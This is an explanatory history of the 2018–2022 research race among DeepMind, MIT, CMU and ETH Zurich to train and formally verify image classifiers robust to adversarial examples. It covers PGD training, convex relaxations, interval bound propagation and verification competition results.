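# DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI team and its rivals: the Madry, Kolter and ETH Zurich SRI labs, 2018–2022

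## Who were the four groups, and what did each try to achieve?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) showed two photographs of a sloth that look the same. A neural network labelled one a three-toed sloth and the other a race car, each with more than 99% confidence, although no pixel differed by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1.

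Between 2018 and 2022, four research groups competed to build image classifiers that withstand such changes. Pushmeet Kohli led a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Aleksander Madry ran a lab at MIT, and Zico Kolter worked with his student Eric Wong at Carnegie Mellon University. Martin Vechev headed the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) lab at ETH Zurich. Much of the competition used two standard collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each has 10,000 test images.

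The groups also defined "slightly" in the same way, using a perturbation radius, ε, which is the most that any pixel may change on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual values are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the task is harder. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means a change of eight levels, while the sloth example needed two. Any ε above 0.5 would make the contest pointless, because an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

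### One problem, two bounds

A classifier normally learns by adjusting its weights, θ, to lower its average loss, a number that grows as the classifier puts less probability on the right label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced that average with a harsher target. (The first author is Madry of MIT, in the Polish spelling.) For an image x with the correct label y, drawn from the data distribution D, they asked for the weights that solve

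$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here δ is the perturbation, and the condition under the "max" keeps every pixel's change within ε. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible. Madry's group traced the formula to robust optimisation and the statistician Abraham Wald, and cited two earlier papers that had considered a version of it for adversarial training, with weaker attacks.

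The inner maximum is hard to compute because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within ε of an image, and finding the highest one exactly takes too long for all but fairly small networks. Researchers therefore estimate it with lower and upper bounds. An attack gives a lower bound because it finds one harmful perturbation, and the loss there cannot exceed the maximum. A relaxation gives an upper bound by replacing the set of outputs that the network can produce within ε with a simpler set that contains all of them. The worst point of this larger set is at least as bad as the true worst case.

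Clean error is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets wrong. Attack error is the share it gets wrong under a given attack, and verified error is the share that nobody has proved safe within ε. The true worst-case error lies between attack error and verified error.

Attack error and verified error both depend on how much computation the tester uses. On the same MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Madry's lab measured an attack error of 6.8% with a 40-step attack from a single starting point, and 10.7% with 100 steps from 20 starting points. Weak attacks understate the true error, whereas verified error can be too high because images the verifier can't resolve count as failures. In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, a 2019 DeepMind paper, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried a relaxation, and counted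 the image as a failure if neither produced an answer. For a small network they trained with the Carnegie Mellon method, the solver ran out of time on 58 of the 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3, which could inflate the verified error by at most 0.58 percentage points.

### Madry's answer: train against a strong attack

The MIT lab worked with the lower bound. It attacked networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), and defended them by running PGD on every training image and using the altered images to train the network.

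1. Take a training image and shift its pixels at random, staying within ε.
2. Compute how the loss would change with each pixel, keep only the sign, and move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
4. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

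In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the permitted range. On MNIST the lab used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it used seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255, so each weight update there required seven extra passes forward and back through the network.

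Step 4 needs justification, since lowering the loss at one perturbed image might raise it at another. Mądry and colleagues cited Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer minimisation when the functions are smooth. They admitted that the theorem's conditions are not met here, because common network components are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

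At large ε, networks trained against a one-step attack learned to recognise that attack's narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD, which repeats the step. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes failed to learn and assigned every image to the same class, while larger ones learned successfully. The lab's best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 54.2% of attacked images and 12.7% of clean ones, compared with 4.8% of clean images for the same design after ordinary training. The lab called its CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory".

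Madry's lab also made a broader conjecture that a network which withstands PGD will withstand every first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only gradients of the loss. The lab restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of a handful of images and found peaks in the loss that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. It argued that another gradient method was therefore unlikely to find a much higher peak, though it allowed that isolated ones might exist. It compared this with cryptography, where a system need only resist attackers with limited computing power. It also made the stronger claim that its approach pointed the way to "guaranteed" robustness.

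DeepMind replied with an example in which PGD missed a successful attack. Gowal and colleagues took a small convolutional network that seemed robust and attacked it on an image of a handwritten eight at ε = 0.1, using 200 PGD steps and 10 random restarts. The network still classified the image as an eight. They then used a mixed-integer programming solver, which searches exhaustively, and it found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify the image as a two. They noted that Tjeng and colleagues had already observed the same effect.

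The image of the eight shows that PGD can find nothing even when an adversarial example exists, so a failed PGD search cannot guarantee that there is none. It does not strictly disprove the conjecture, because an exhaustive solver is not a first-order attack, ten restarts are far fewer than 100,000, and a single image cannot show how often PGD misses.

### Where the groups came from

Madry's lab wanted to build networks that hold up against the strongest attacks anyone can run. Its 2017 paper treats attack and defence as two halves of one optimisation problem. The lab released its code with the paper and publicly challenged other researchers to break its MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

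Kolter and Wong shared that background but wanted proof. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018), their first major paper on the subject, they described the field as an arms race that attackers were winning. Other researchers had broken many of the defences submitted to a recent machine-learning conference before the reviewers had finished. Where a single failure can have serious consequences, they argued, a defence should come with a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. They presented their method as the next step after Madry's. It finds a convex set containing every output the network can produce when the input changes by at most ε, and trains the network on the worst point in that set. This produced an MNIST classifier with a verified error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1, compared with 35% for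 a concurrent method by Raghunathan and colleagues that handled only two-layer networks.

The ETH lab came from program analysis, the study of how to prove facts about software without running it on every input. Its main tool was abstract interpretation, which encloses all possible inputs in a simple shape and tracks that shape through the program. In a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*), Kohli compared this to a room, which holds infinitely many points but can be enclosed by four walls, a floor and a ceiling. In 2018 Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Vechev applied the method to training. They passed such shapes through a network layer by layer and trained the network to keep the final shape on the correct side of the decision boundary.

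Kohli described that room to explain his own team's work, and his background helps account for the overlap with ETH. As an undergraduate in India, he won an internship with a formal verification group at Microsoft Research in Redmond. He then did a doctorate in discrete optimisation for computer vision, spent years at Microsoft, and joined DeepMind in about 2017. There he set out to make sure that people could stress-test machine-learning systems before deploying them. He liked to compare neural networks with the Windows of the 1990s, which crashed often until decades of work on testing and verification made failures rare.

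The team's March 2019 post develops the same comparison. It defines a bug as any behaviour that departs from a system's specification, which includes adversarial examples. The team, then called the Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, had seven members: Kohli, Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. The group had three aims.

- Testing meant searching actively for the worst failures. In 2018 Uesato and colleagues were among several teams to find that supposedly robust classifiers had almost no accuracy left under stronger attacks. The group tested game-playing agents in the same spirit. Agents that matched people on average at finding their way through 3D mazes failed completely on some very simple ones, and the search turned up in minutes failures that random testing would have needed days to find.
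- Training meant building networks that meet a specification from the start. The group's best-known method here was interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network.
- Proof meant showing that no permitted input can break the specification. Dvijotham and colleagues, in one of the team's first major papers (2018), recast this as a search for the largest possible violation and used optimisation theory to put a ceiling on it. Their method never certifies an unsafe network, but it can fail to certify a safe one.

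This programme was broader than any rival's, and small pixel changes were only one of many specifications that interested the group. Kohli and colleagues also mentioned consistency with the laws of physics. In the interview, Kohli said that writing down what people want from a system was harder than checking it: "you can only verify what you can specify". That is a fair criticism of all four groups' work, including his own team's. A limit of ε on the change to each pixel is easy to write down, but it does not cover a rotated digit or a photograph taken in fog. Madry's lab had already called for better measures of visual similarity in 2017.

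DeepMind also had a technical AGI safety team, which studied the risks of much more powerful future systems. Kohli, whose own team worked on the problems of present-day systems, called the two "sister teams" that shared techniques.

### What became of them

By 2021 the group was called the Robust and Verified AI team. Dvijotham used that name in the abstract of a talk, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Neural Network Verification*, which also credited collaborators at Google and at Carnegie Mellon, Kolter's university. Kohli was already running DeepMind's science programme as well by June 2019, when Wiblin and Harris published their interview with him. He is now Chief Scientist of Google Cloud and a vice president at Google DeepMind, where, according to Google's *Pushmeet Kohli*, he leads a unit that works on biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Its best-known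 product is AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning system for predicting protein structures. The unit also developed SynthID, a tool for watermarking AI-generated content, according to Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli*.

Two of his three rivals took safety roles at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Madry became its head of preparedness, in charge of tracking catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. In July 2024, the company moved him to a job on AI reasoning, NBC Connecticut reported. He resigned in May 2026 and returned in October to work with the OpenAI scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). Kolter was leading the company's safety panel as of November 2025, according to a profile by O'Brien (2025), *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most…*.

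## How did their ways of proving robustness differ, and which proved more?

Carnegie Mellon, DeepMind and ETH Zurich did most of the competing work on proofs, and each published methods for checking a trained network in 2018. Their methods drew on different branches of mathematics but gave nearly the same bounds for the most common kind of network.

That kind of network alternates linear layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs, with ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU replaces each negative sum with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Weighted sums are easy to bound, but each neuron whose sum could have either sign within ε doubles the number of cases to check. Bak (2020) pointed out in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that a network of 300 neurons could in theory require 2³⁰⁰ separate sets. Relaxations avoid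 the doubling by covering both cases with one simpler shape.

To prove an image safe, a verifier bounds how far each wrong class's score can rise above the right class's score. If the bound is negative for all nine wrong classes, no permitted perturbation can change the label.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

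The true maximum of y is 2. If both sums are positive, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁. If only one is positive, y equals that sum, which cannot exceed 2. The true minimum is 0, for instance when both inputs are 0.

The simplest way to bound y is interval arithmetic, the calculation behind DeepMind's IBP. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the lower and upper limits on the sums are

$$\underline{z} = [W]_+\,\underline{x} + [W]_-\,\overline{x} + b, \qquad \overline{z} = [W]_+\,\overline{x} + [W]_-\,\underline{x} + b,$$

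where [W]₊ contains only the positive weights and [W]₋ only the negative ones. The ReLU then acts on each limit separately. Here both sums lie between −2 and 2, both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper limit is twice the truth because the first sum reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, the second only when x₂ = −1, and the limits do not record this conflict.

Linear bounds do record it, because they express each neuron in terms of the inputs. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative limit ℓ and a positive limit u, the function stays below the straight line that joins its two end points:

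$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

With ℓ = −2 and u = 2, the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y ≤ 3.

The lower bound depends on the slope chosen for each neuron. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, and if both neurons use the same slope, y ≥ 2αx₁ ≥ −2α. A slope of 0 gives the true minimum, 0, but a slope of 1/2 gives −1, which is looser than the interval bound. Linear bounds are usually much tighter than interval bounds, but not for every quantity.

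### Three routes to one relaxation

Wong and Kolter enclosed each undecided ReLU in a triangle, formed by the upper line and the conditions that the output is at least 0 and at least z. Rüdiger Ehlers had used the same triangle in 2017 as one step of an exact solver. Once triangles replace all the ReLUs, finding the worst case becomes a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Computers solve single linear programs well, but this one has a variable for every neuron and would have to be solved again for every image and every wrong class.

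They therefore used the program's dual, a second optimisation problem in which any permitted solution gives a valid bound on the first. Its free variables are the slopes α, one for each undecided neuron. For any choice of slopes, a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network computes the bound, using roughly as much computation as the backward pass in ordinary training. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − ℓ) rather than searching for the best slopes. In the example, this gives a slope of 1/2 and bounds of −1 and 3. A poor slope makes the bound looser but still valid. They computed the limits ℓ and u by applying the same procedure one layer at a time, because loose limits in early layers allow the attacker impossible combinations of values in later ones.

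Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, treated the equations of every layer as constraints on their search for the largest violation. The DeepMind team then removed these equations and put a price on breaking each one. Any genuine run of the network satisfies all the equations and pays nothing, so the maximum of the new problem can never fall below the true one, whatever the prices. This is called a Lagrangian relaxation. It splits the work into small separate problems. For a neuron with activation function h, limits z̲ and z̄, and prices μ and λ, the task is only

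$$\max_{\underline{z}\,\le\, z\,\le\,\overline{z}}\ \mu z - \lambda h(z).$$

The team worked out the bound for ReLUs and for the smooth functions tanh and sigmoid. An optimiser then adjusts the Lagrange multipliers to lower the total bound. Any set of multipliers gives a valid bound, so a user can stop the optimiser at any time.

This made the method the most general of the three. Wong and Kolter's 2018 derivation covered only ReLU networks, while DeepMind's applied to any activation function and to a wider range of specifications. One specification limited both the number of pixels an attacker could change and the size of each change. Another bounded how far an attacker with a budget shared between two handwritten digits could push the sum of the predicted digits from the true sum. The team also bounded how often a classifier's forecast of a GitHub project's activity would change if someone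 altered the input by up to 3% at each step.

DeepMind's bounds nearly matched the best attacks for perturbations up to about 2/255 on image classifiers with smooth activations, given 300 seconds for each pair of image and wrong class. The semidefinite method of Raghunathan and colleagues gave useful bounds only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons. Dvijotham and colleagues also reported what they believed were the first non-trivial verified bounds on CIFAR-10, for a network whose quality they called "rather poor". They acknowledged that Wong and Kolter achieved stronger results at larger radii, on networks trained to make the proof succeed.

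For ReLU networks, the extra generality did not make the relaxation tighter. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that their dual is then equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's linear program, which also underlies Wong and Kolter's method. The remaining difference was that DeepMind could spend more time looking for a good dual solution, while Carnegie Mellon took a reasonable one immediately, which made its bound quick enough to compute for use in training.

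The ETH lab used abstract interpretation. In its 2018 system AI2, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, the enclosing shape can be a box, which amounts to interval arithmetic, or a zonotope, in which neurons share variables so that common terms can cancel. The lab's DeepZ, also from 2018, improved how zonotopes handle the ReLU. It encloses an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − ℓ). In the example, these lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1, and y lies between −1 and 3, the same range that Wong and Kolter's method gives.

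DeepPoly followed in 2019. It keeps the upper line but chooses the lower one separately for each neuron, using 0 if −ℓ ≥ u and z otherwise. It then substitutes each layer's lines into the next until only the inputs remain. In the example, this rule selects 0 as the lower line, so DeepPoly finds the true minimum and still gives 3 as the maximum.

Some of these methods were equivalent, by the ETH lab's own account. Its paper *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) lists DeepZ as equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation and to two methods from other groups, Fast-Lin and Neurify. DeepPoly gives the same bounds as CROWN, which a group including Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh published in 2018. CROWN's developers also describe the two as mathematically equivalent and concurrent.

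| Method | Bounds on y in the example | Measured tightness |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP, Box) | 0 to 4 | 0.73 |
| Wong and Kolter, DeepZ | −1 to 3 | 3.00 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 to 3 | 3.36 |
| True range | 0 to 2 | – |

The last column comes from Jovanović and colleagues. They took one ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the share of images that each method could certify as ε grew, and measured the area under the curve. The scores would differ on another network, and nobody has proved that DeepPoly beats DeepZ on every neuron. The large gap in the scores is between intervals and all the other methods.

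### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

Even the better linear bounds could fail badly on networks that had not been trained for verification. CROWN's developers adversarially trained two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 and tested them with PGD and with plain CROWN. On the smaller network, error was 45.2% under PGD attack and verified error was 73.1%. On the larger network, which resisted the attack better, the figures were 38.6% and 99.8%, so CROWN could prove almost nothing about it.

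In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues, including Zhang and Hsieh, examined whether tighter linear bounds could close such gaps. They placed the existing linear-programming verifiers in one framework and used more than 22 CPU-years to solve its best possible relaxation exactly, without shortcuts such as Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes. Large gaps remained, and they concluded that the whole class of methods faces "an inherent barrier".

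The worked example shows why. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both sums equal 1. Each ReLU then outputs 1, but its triangle allows any value up to 1.5, so together the triangles allow a total of up to 3. The triangle is already the tightest convex shape around a ReLU when only the range of its summed input is known, so better slopes or a better solver cannot reduce the 3.

One way past the barrier is to use more information about each neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives tighter inequalities for single neurons, and its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest method that the barrier allows on networks from an ETH collection. The idea also works on the example. Since x₁ is at most 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) cannot exceed 1 + x₂, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) cannot exceed 1 − x₂. Adding these bounds gives the exact maximum, 2. The barrier therefore applies to methods that use only a neuron's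 summed input, not to every method that handles neurons one at a time.

ETH bounded groups of neurons jointly. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced the approach in 2019 in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, and the lab extended it in 2021 with a method called PRIMA. In the example, the absolute values of the two sums never add up to more than 2, so a joint constraint can limit the sum of the two outputs to 2. Jovanović and colleagues described multi-neuron relaxations as needing a prohibitive amount of computation compared with linear ones.

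DeepMind pursued semidefinite programming, which adds constraints on the products of neuron values. An exact ReLU always satisfies

$$\text{output} \times (\text{output} - \text{input}) = 0,$$

because either the output is zero or it equals the input. A semidefinite relaxation treats every product as a new variable and requires the table of all products to be consistent in a weaker, convex sense. On the worked example the basic version gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is better than any triangle but still short of exact.

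Earlier semidefinite solvers ran out of time and memory on all but small networks. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues from DeepMind, Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley presented an algorithm that needs memory proportional only to the number of neurons and a fixed number of passes through the network at each step. On two networks trained without regard to verification, the kind for which linear bounds are weakest, it cut verified error from 99% to 12% on MNIST and from 94% to 60% on CIFAR-10. In 2021, Jovanović and colleagues still considered semidefinite methods limited to smaller networks than linear methods could handle.

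Branch-and-bound splits the problem until simple bounds suffice. A verifier picks an undecided ReLU and considers its positive and negative cases separately, since the neuron is exactly linear in each. If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits another neuron. In the example, splitting only the first neuron leaves a bound of 3 in the positive case. Splitting both produces four cases with maxima of 2, 2, 2 and 0, so the exact answer is 2. With unlimited time the method settles every question about a ReLU network, although the number of cases can double with each split. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way of choosing splits that worked on convolutional image networks where earlier methods often failed. Its co-authors included Kohli, along with Philip Torr and Pawan Kumar of Oxford.

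DeepMind and Kolter also worked together on another kind of proof. In 2020 Dvijotham, Hayes, Kolter, Kohli and colleagues published *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using f-Divergences*. A smoothed classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, a small perturbation to the image cannot change the result. Such proofs scale to larger networks than relaxations do because they don't require analyzing individual neurons. In practice they hold only with high probability, since they rely on a random sample of noisy copies, and each classification requires running the network many times.

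### The verification competition

From 2020 the groups could test their tools against each other in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Entrants receive networks and specifications, and must prove each specification or find a counterexample within a time limit. The first edition covered the robustness of image classifiers and also included networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

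That edition had no winner. Johnson (2020) explained in *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation* that the field was in its infancy and that the competition would be friendly, without rankings. Eight tools took part, including ETH's ERAN, which builds on DeepZ and DeepPoly. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) write in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that the results were not comparable because the teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had 4 to 40 processors.

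DeepMind came close to entering the competition. Bak's list of 18 intended participants for 2020 included a branch-and-bound tool from "Oxford / DeepMind" and another tool with DeepMind among its five institutions. In the final record, Brix and colleagues list the branch-and-bound tool, Oval, under Oxford alone, and no tool under DeepMind in any of the three years. Two of the papers behind Oval have Kohli as a co-author, and one of these also has Dvijotham, so Oval still drew on DeepMind's ideas.

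The 2021 competition was the first with rankings. The organisers ran twelve tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned up to ten points plus a small bonus for speed, a wrong one lost 100, and the best tool on each of the eight scored benchmarks received 100. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, reported these leading scores:

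| Tool | Institutions | Score (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia, UCLA | 779.7 |
| VeriNet | Imperial College London | 705.0 |
| ERAN | ETH Zurich, Illinois | 643.4 |
| Oval | Oxford | 581.8 |

The winning team included Kolter and Zhang, who had by then moved to Carnegie Mellon. Their tool runs CROWN on graphics processors. It uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes α, which Wong and Kolter had fixed in advance, and then applies branch-and-bound to the remaining cases.

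ERAN and Oval shared third place because their order depended on how the organisers corrected for start-up time. The scores understate how well both tools did. Oval entered only seven of the eight scored benchmarks, so its average per benchmark entered was slightly higher than ERAN's. ERAN guarded against rounding errors, which made its guarantee stricter than its rivals' but earned it no extra points. The arithmetic this requires can be up to 64 times slower than the fastest alternative.

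ETH did better in 2022 with a new tool, MN-BaB, which combines its multi-neuron constraints with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It came second of eleven, behind α,β-CROWN and ahead of VeriNet. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists Kolter as one of the winning team's four advisers. ETH also helped run the event. Mark Niklas Müller, the report's first author, worked on MN-BaB, and the SRI lab paid for the entrants' test runs. However, an automatic system evaluated all the tools, and any tool that reported a violation had to supply the counterexample.

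By then the top two used much the same method. Both split the problem into cases, computed linear bounds on graphics processors, and tightened those bounds with constraints that link several neurons, an idea that Brix and colleagues trace to ERAN's 2021 entry. On this evidence, Kolter's collaboration with the CROWN group proved the most, with ETH close behind in 2022. But the competition compares finished tools, so the results depend on engineering as well as mathematics. Teams could also tune their tools to each benchmark, and tools that supported every type of network had an advantage in the ranking.

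α,β-CROWN also won the latest edition, in July 2026, with 2,344.0 points to 2,278.6 for Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list no entrant from ETH, DeepMind or Carnegie Mellon.

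## Did DeepMind's simple interval training beat the tighter methods?

At the larger radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DeepMind's interval-trained networks had much lower verified errors than networks trained with tighter relaxations, even though interval bounds were by far the weakest way to prove an ordinary network safe. A Carnegie Mellon method stayed ahead at 2/255, and a later correction removed about half of DeepMind's lead at 8/255.

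### The recipe

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, described the method, and the team presented it at a computer-vision conference the following year. Each training step runs the image through the network as usual and also uses interval arithmetic to find a range for each class's score. The method then assumes the worst. The right class, y, gets its lowest possible score and every other class gets its highest:

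$$\hat z_k(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} \overline{z}_k(\varepsilon) & \text{if } k \neq y,\\ \underline{z}_k(\varepsilon) & \text{if } k = y. \end{cases}$$

Perhaps no single perturbation could produce all these scores at once, but none can do more harm, so the loss at these scores is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. Training minimises a mixture of this bound and the ordinary loss on the clean image:

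$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y).$$

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The weight κ falls gradually from 1 to 1/2, so that the network first learns to classify clean images, while ε rises slowly from 0 to its target. The team found in its tests that this slow rise was necessary. The target could exceed the radius used in testing. The best network for ε = 0.3 on MNIST was trained with a target of 0.4.

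The team also merged the last layer of the network with the comparison between classes. Suppose a neuron h lies between 0 and 2, the right class scores h + 1 and a wrong class scores h. Separate intervals allow the wrong class to reach 2 while the right class falls to 1, so the proof fails. Subtracting the right class's formula from the wrong class's first gives −1 for every value of h, so the proof succeeds. Merging helped a little on every dataset, mostly for small networks.

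Interval training is also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training, 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, and two minutes for the Carnegie Mellon method. DeepMind used the time saved to tune its settings more thoroughly and to train larger networks. Its largest network for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had 230,000 hidden neurons, but the team could not run the Carnegie Mellon method on any network larger than its 47,000-neuron one.

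### The results

DeepMind compared IBP with three other ways of training networks for proof.

- Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* (2018), had extended Wong and Kolter's method to larger networks. They used random projections to estimate the most expensive terms in the bounds.
- Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, including Madry, took a different route in 2019. They penalised neurons whose sign could change within ε, which left an exact solver with fewer cases to check after training.
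- Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind had trained a second network in 2018 to propose good solutions to the dual problem, while the first network learned to classify. They called this second network a learned verifier.

Gowal and colleagues reported these verified errors, in per cent:

| Test | IBP | Wong and colleagues, published | Same method, re-run by DeepMind | Xiao and colleagues | Learned verifiers |
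|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 2.23 | 3.67 | 3.01 | 4.40 | 4.44 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 8.05 | 43.10 | 26.92 | 19.32 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 49.98 | 46.11 | 49.96 | 54.07 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 67.96 | 78.22 | 79.21 | 79.73 | 73.33 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. DeepMind checked its own networks with an exact solver, as Xiao and colleagues did, while the published figures for Wong's method and the learned verifiers came from looser checks that may overstate the error. Xiao's figure at ε = 0.1 comes from only 1,000 images, and the learned verifiers were tested at a radius of about 7.65/255, slightly smaller than 8/255. These differences are too small to explain IBP's lead at MNIST ε = 0.3, where DeepMind re-ran Wong's method with the exact solver and still found an error of 26.92%. At 2/255 the re-run was level with IBP, but Wong's published network beat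 both.

IBP succeeded because training pushes the network's weights towards values for which the crude interval bounds are close to exact. On the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, intervals alone gave a verified error of 8.21%, only 0.16 points above the exact solver's figure. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where intervals gave 55.88% and the exact solver gave 49.98%.

A network trained with IBP adapts specifically to interval bounds. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), by the developers of CROWN and others, tested a smaller IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3. Intervals gave a verified error of 10.68%. Plain CROWN and Wong and Kolter's relaxation are much tighter than intervals on ordinary networks, but here they gave 65.26% and 97.77%.

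IBP training greatly increased errors on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network trained for ε = 8/255 misclassified 50.51% of them, compared with 16.66% after ordinary training. DeepMind also trained what it believed to be the first network with a meaningful guarantee on ImageNet, using images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 its verified error was 93.87%, better than the 99.9% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes, but its clean error was 84.04%.

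IBP did not overtake Madry's method against actual attacks either. On networks of the sizes DeepMind trained, IBP had a lower attack error for perturbations of 8/255, at 65.23% compared with 75.95% for Madry's method. But Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that the best published network trained with Madry's method had an error of 52.96% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 60.1% for their own network under an attack of the same length.

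### Who trained with intervals first?

ETH trained networks with interval bounds before DeepMind did. DiffAI, the 2018 training system by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, used boxes and hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope gives each neuron its own error term as well as terms it shares with other neurons, and a box is a hybrid zonotope with no shared terms. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind cited DiffAI and acknowledged that earlier papers had studied the core of IBP "to some extent". They claimed the loss function, the merged last layer and the training schedule as their own improvements.

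The ETH lab accepts most of this in its reply, *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (first released in 2019). Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) describe IBP as a use of the framework that DiffAI introduced, and write that it improved on DiffAI's results while still training with intervals. On this account, ETH deserves credit for the idea and DeepMind for making it work well, and nothing in either paper contradicts this.

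DeepMind left DiffAI out of its main table and compared it with IBP in an appendix because the two systems normalised images differently. If software rescales the pixels before applying ε, the same ε corresponds to a different change to the original image. DeepMind wrote that it had confirmed with DiffAI's developers that the IBP results were "significantly better". Zhang and colleagues nevertheless listed DiffAI's 2018 verified error of 47.8% at 2/255 beside IBP's without mentioning the difference in normalisation. Because of that difference, DiffAI's apparent lead over IBP there is not reliable evidence that it performed better.

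ETH's next paper removed the difficulty by making normalisation a fixed layer inside each network, so that ε always applied to the original pixels. It also added "abstract layers", which control when the verifier keeps or drops shared error terms without changing the network's ordinary output. Using these layers and new training schemes, Mirman and colleagues trained networks of up to about 100 layers. Their best verified error at 8/255 was 76.8%, well above IBP's.

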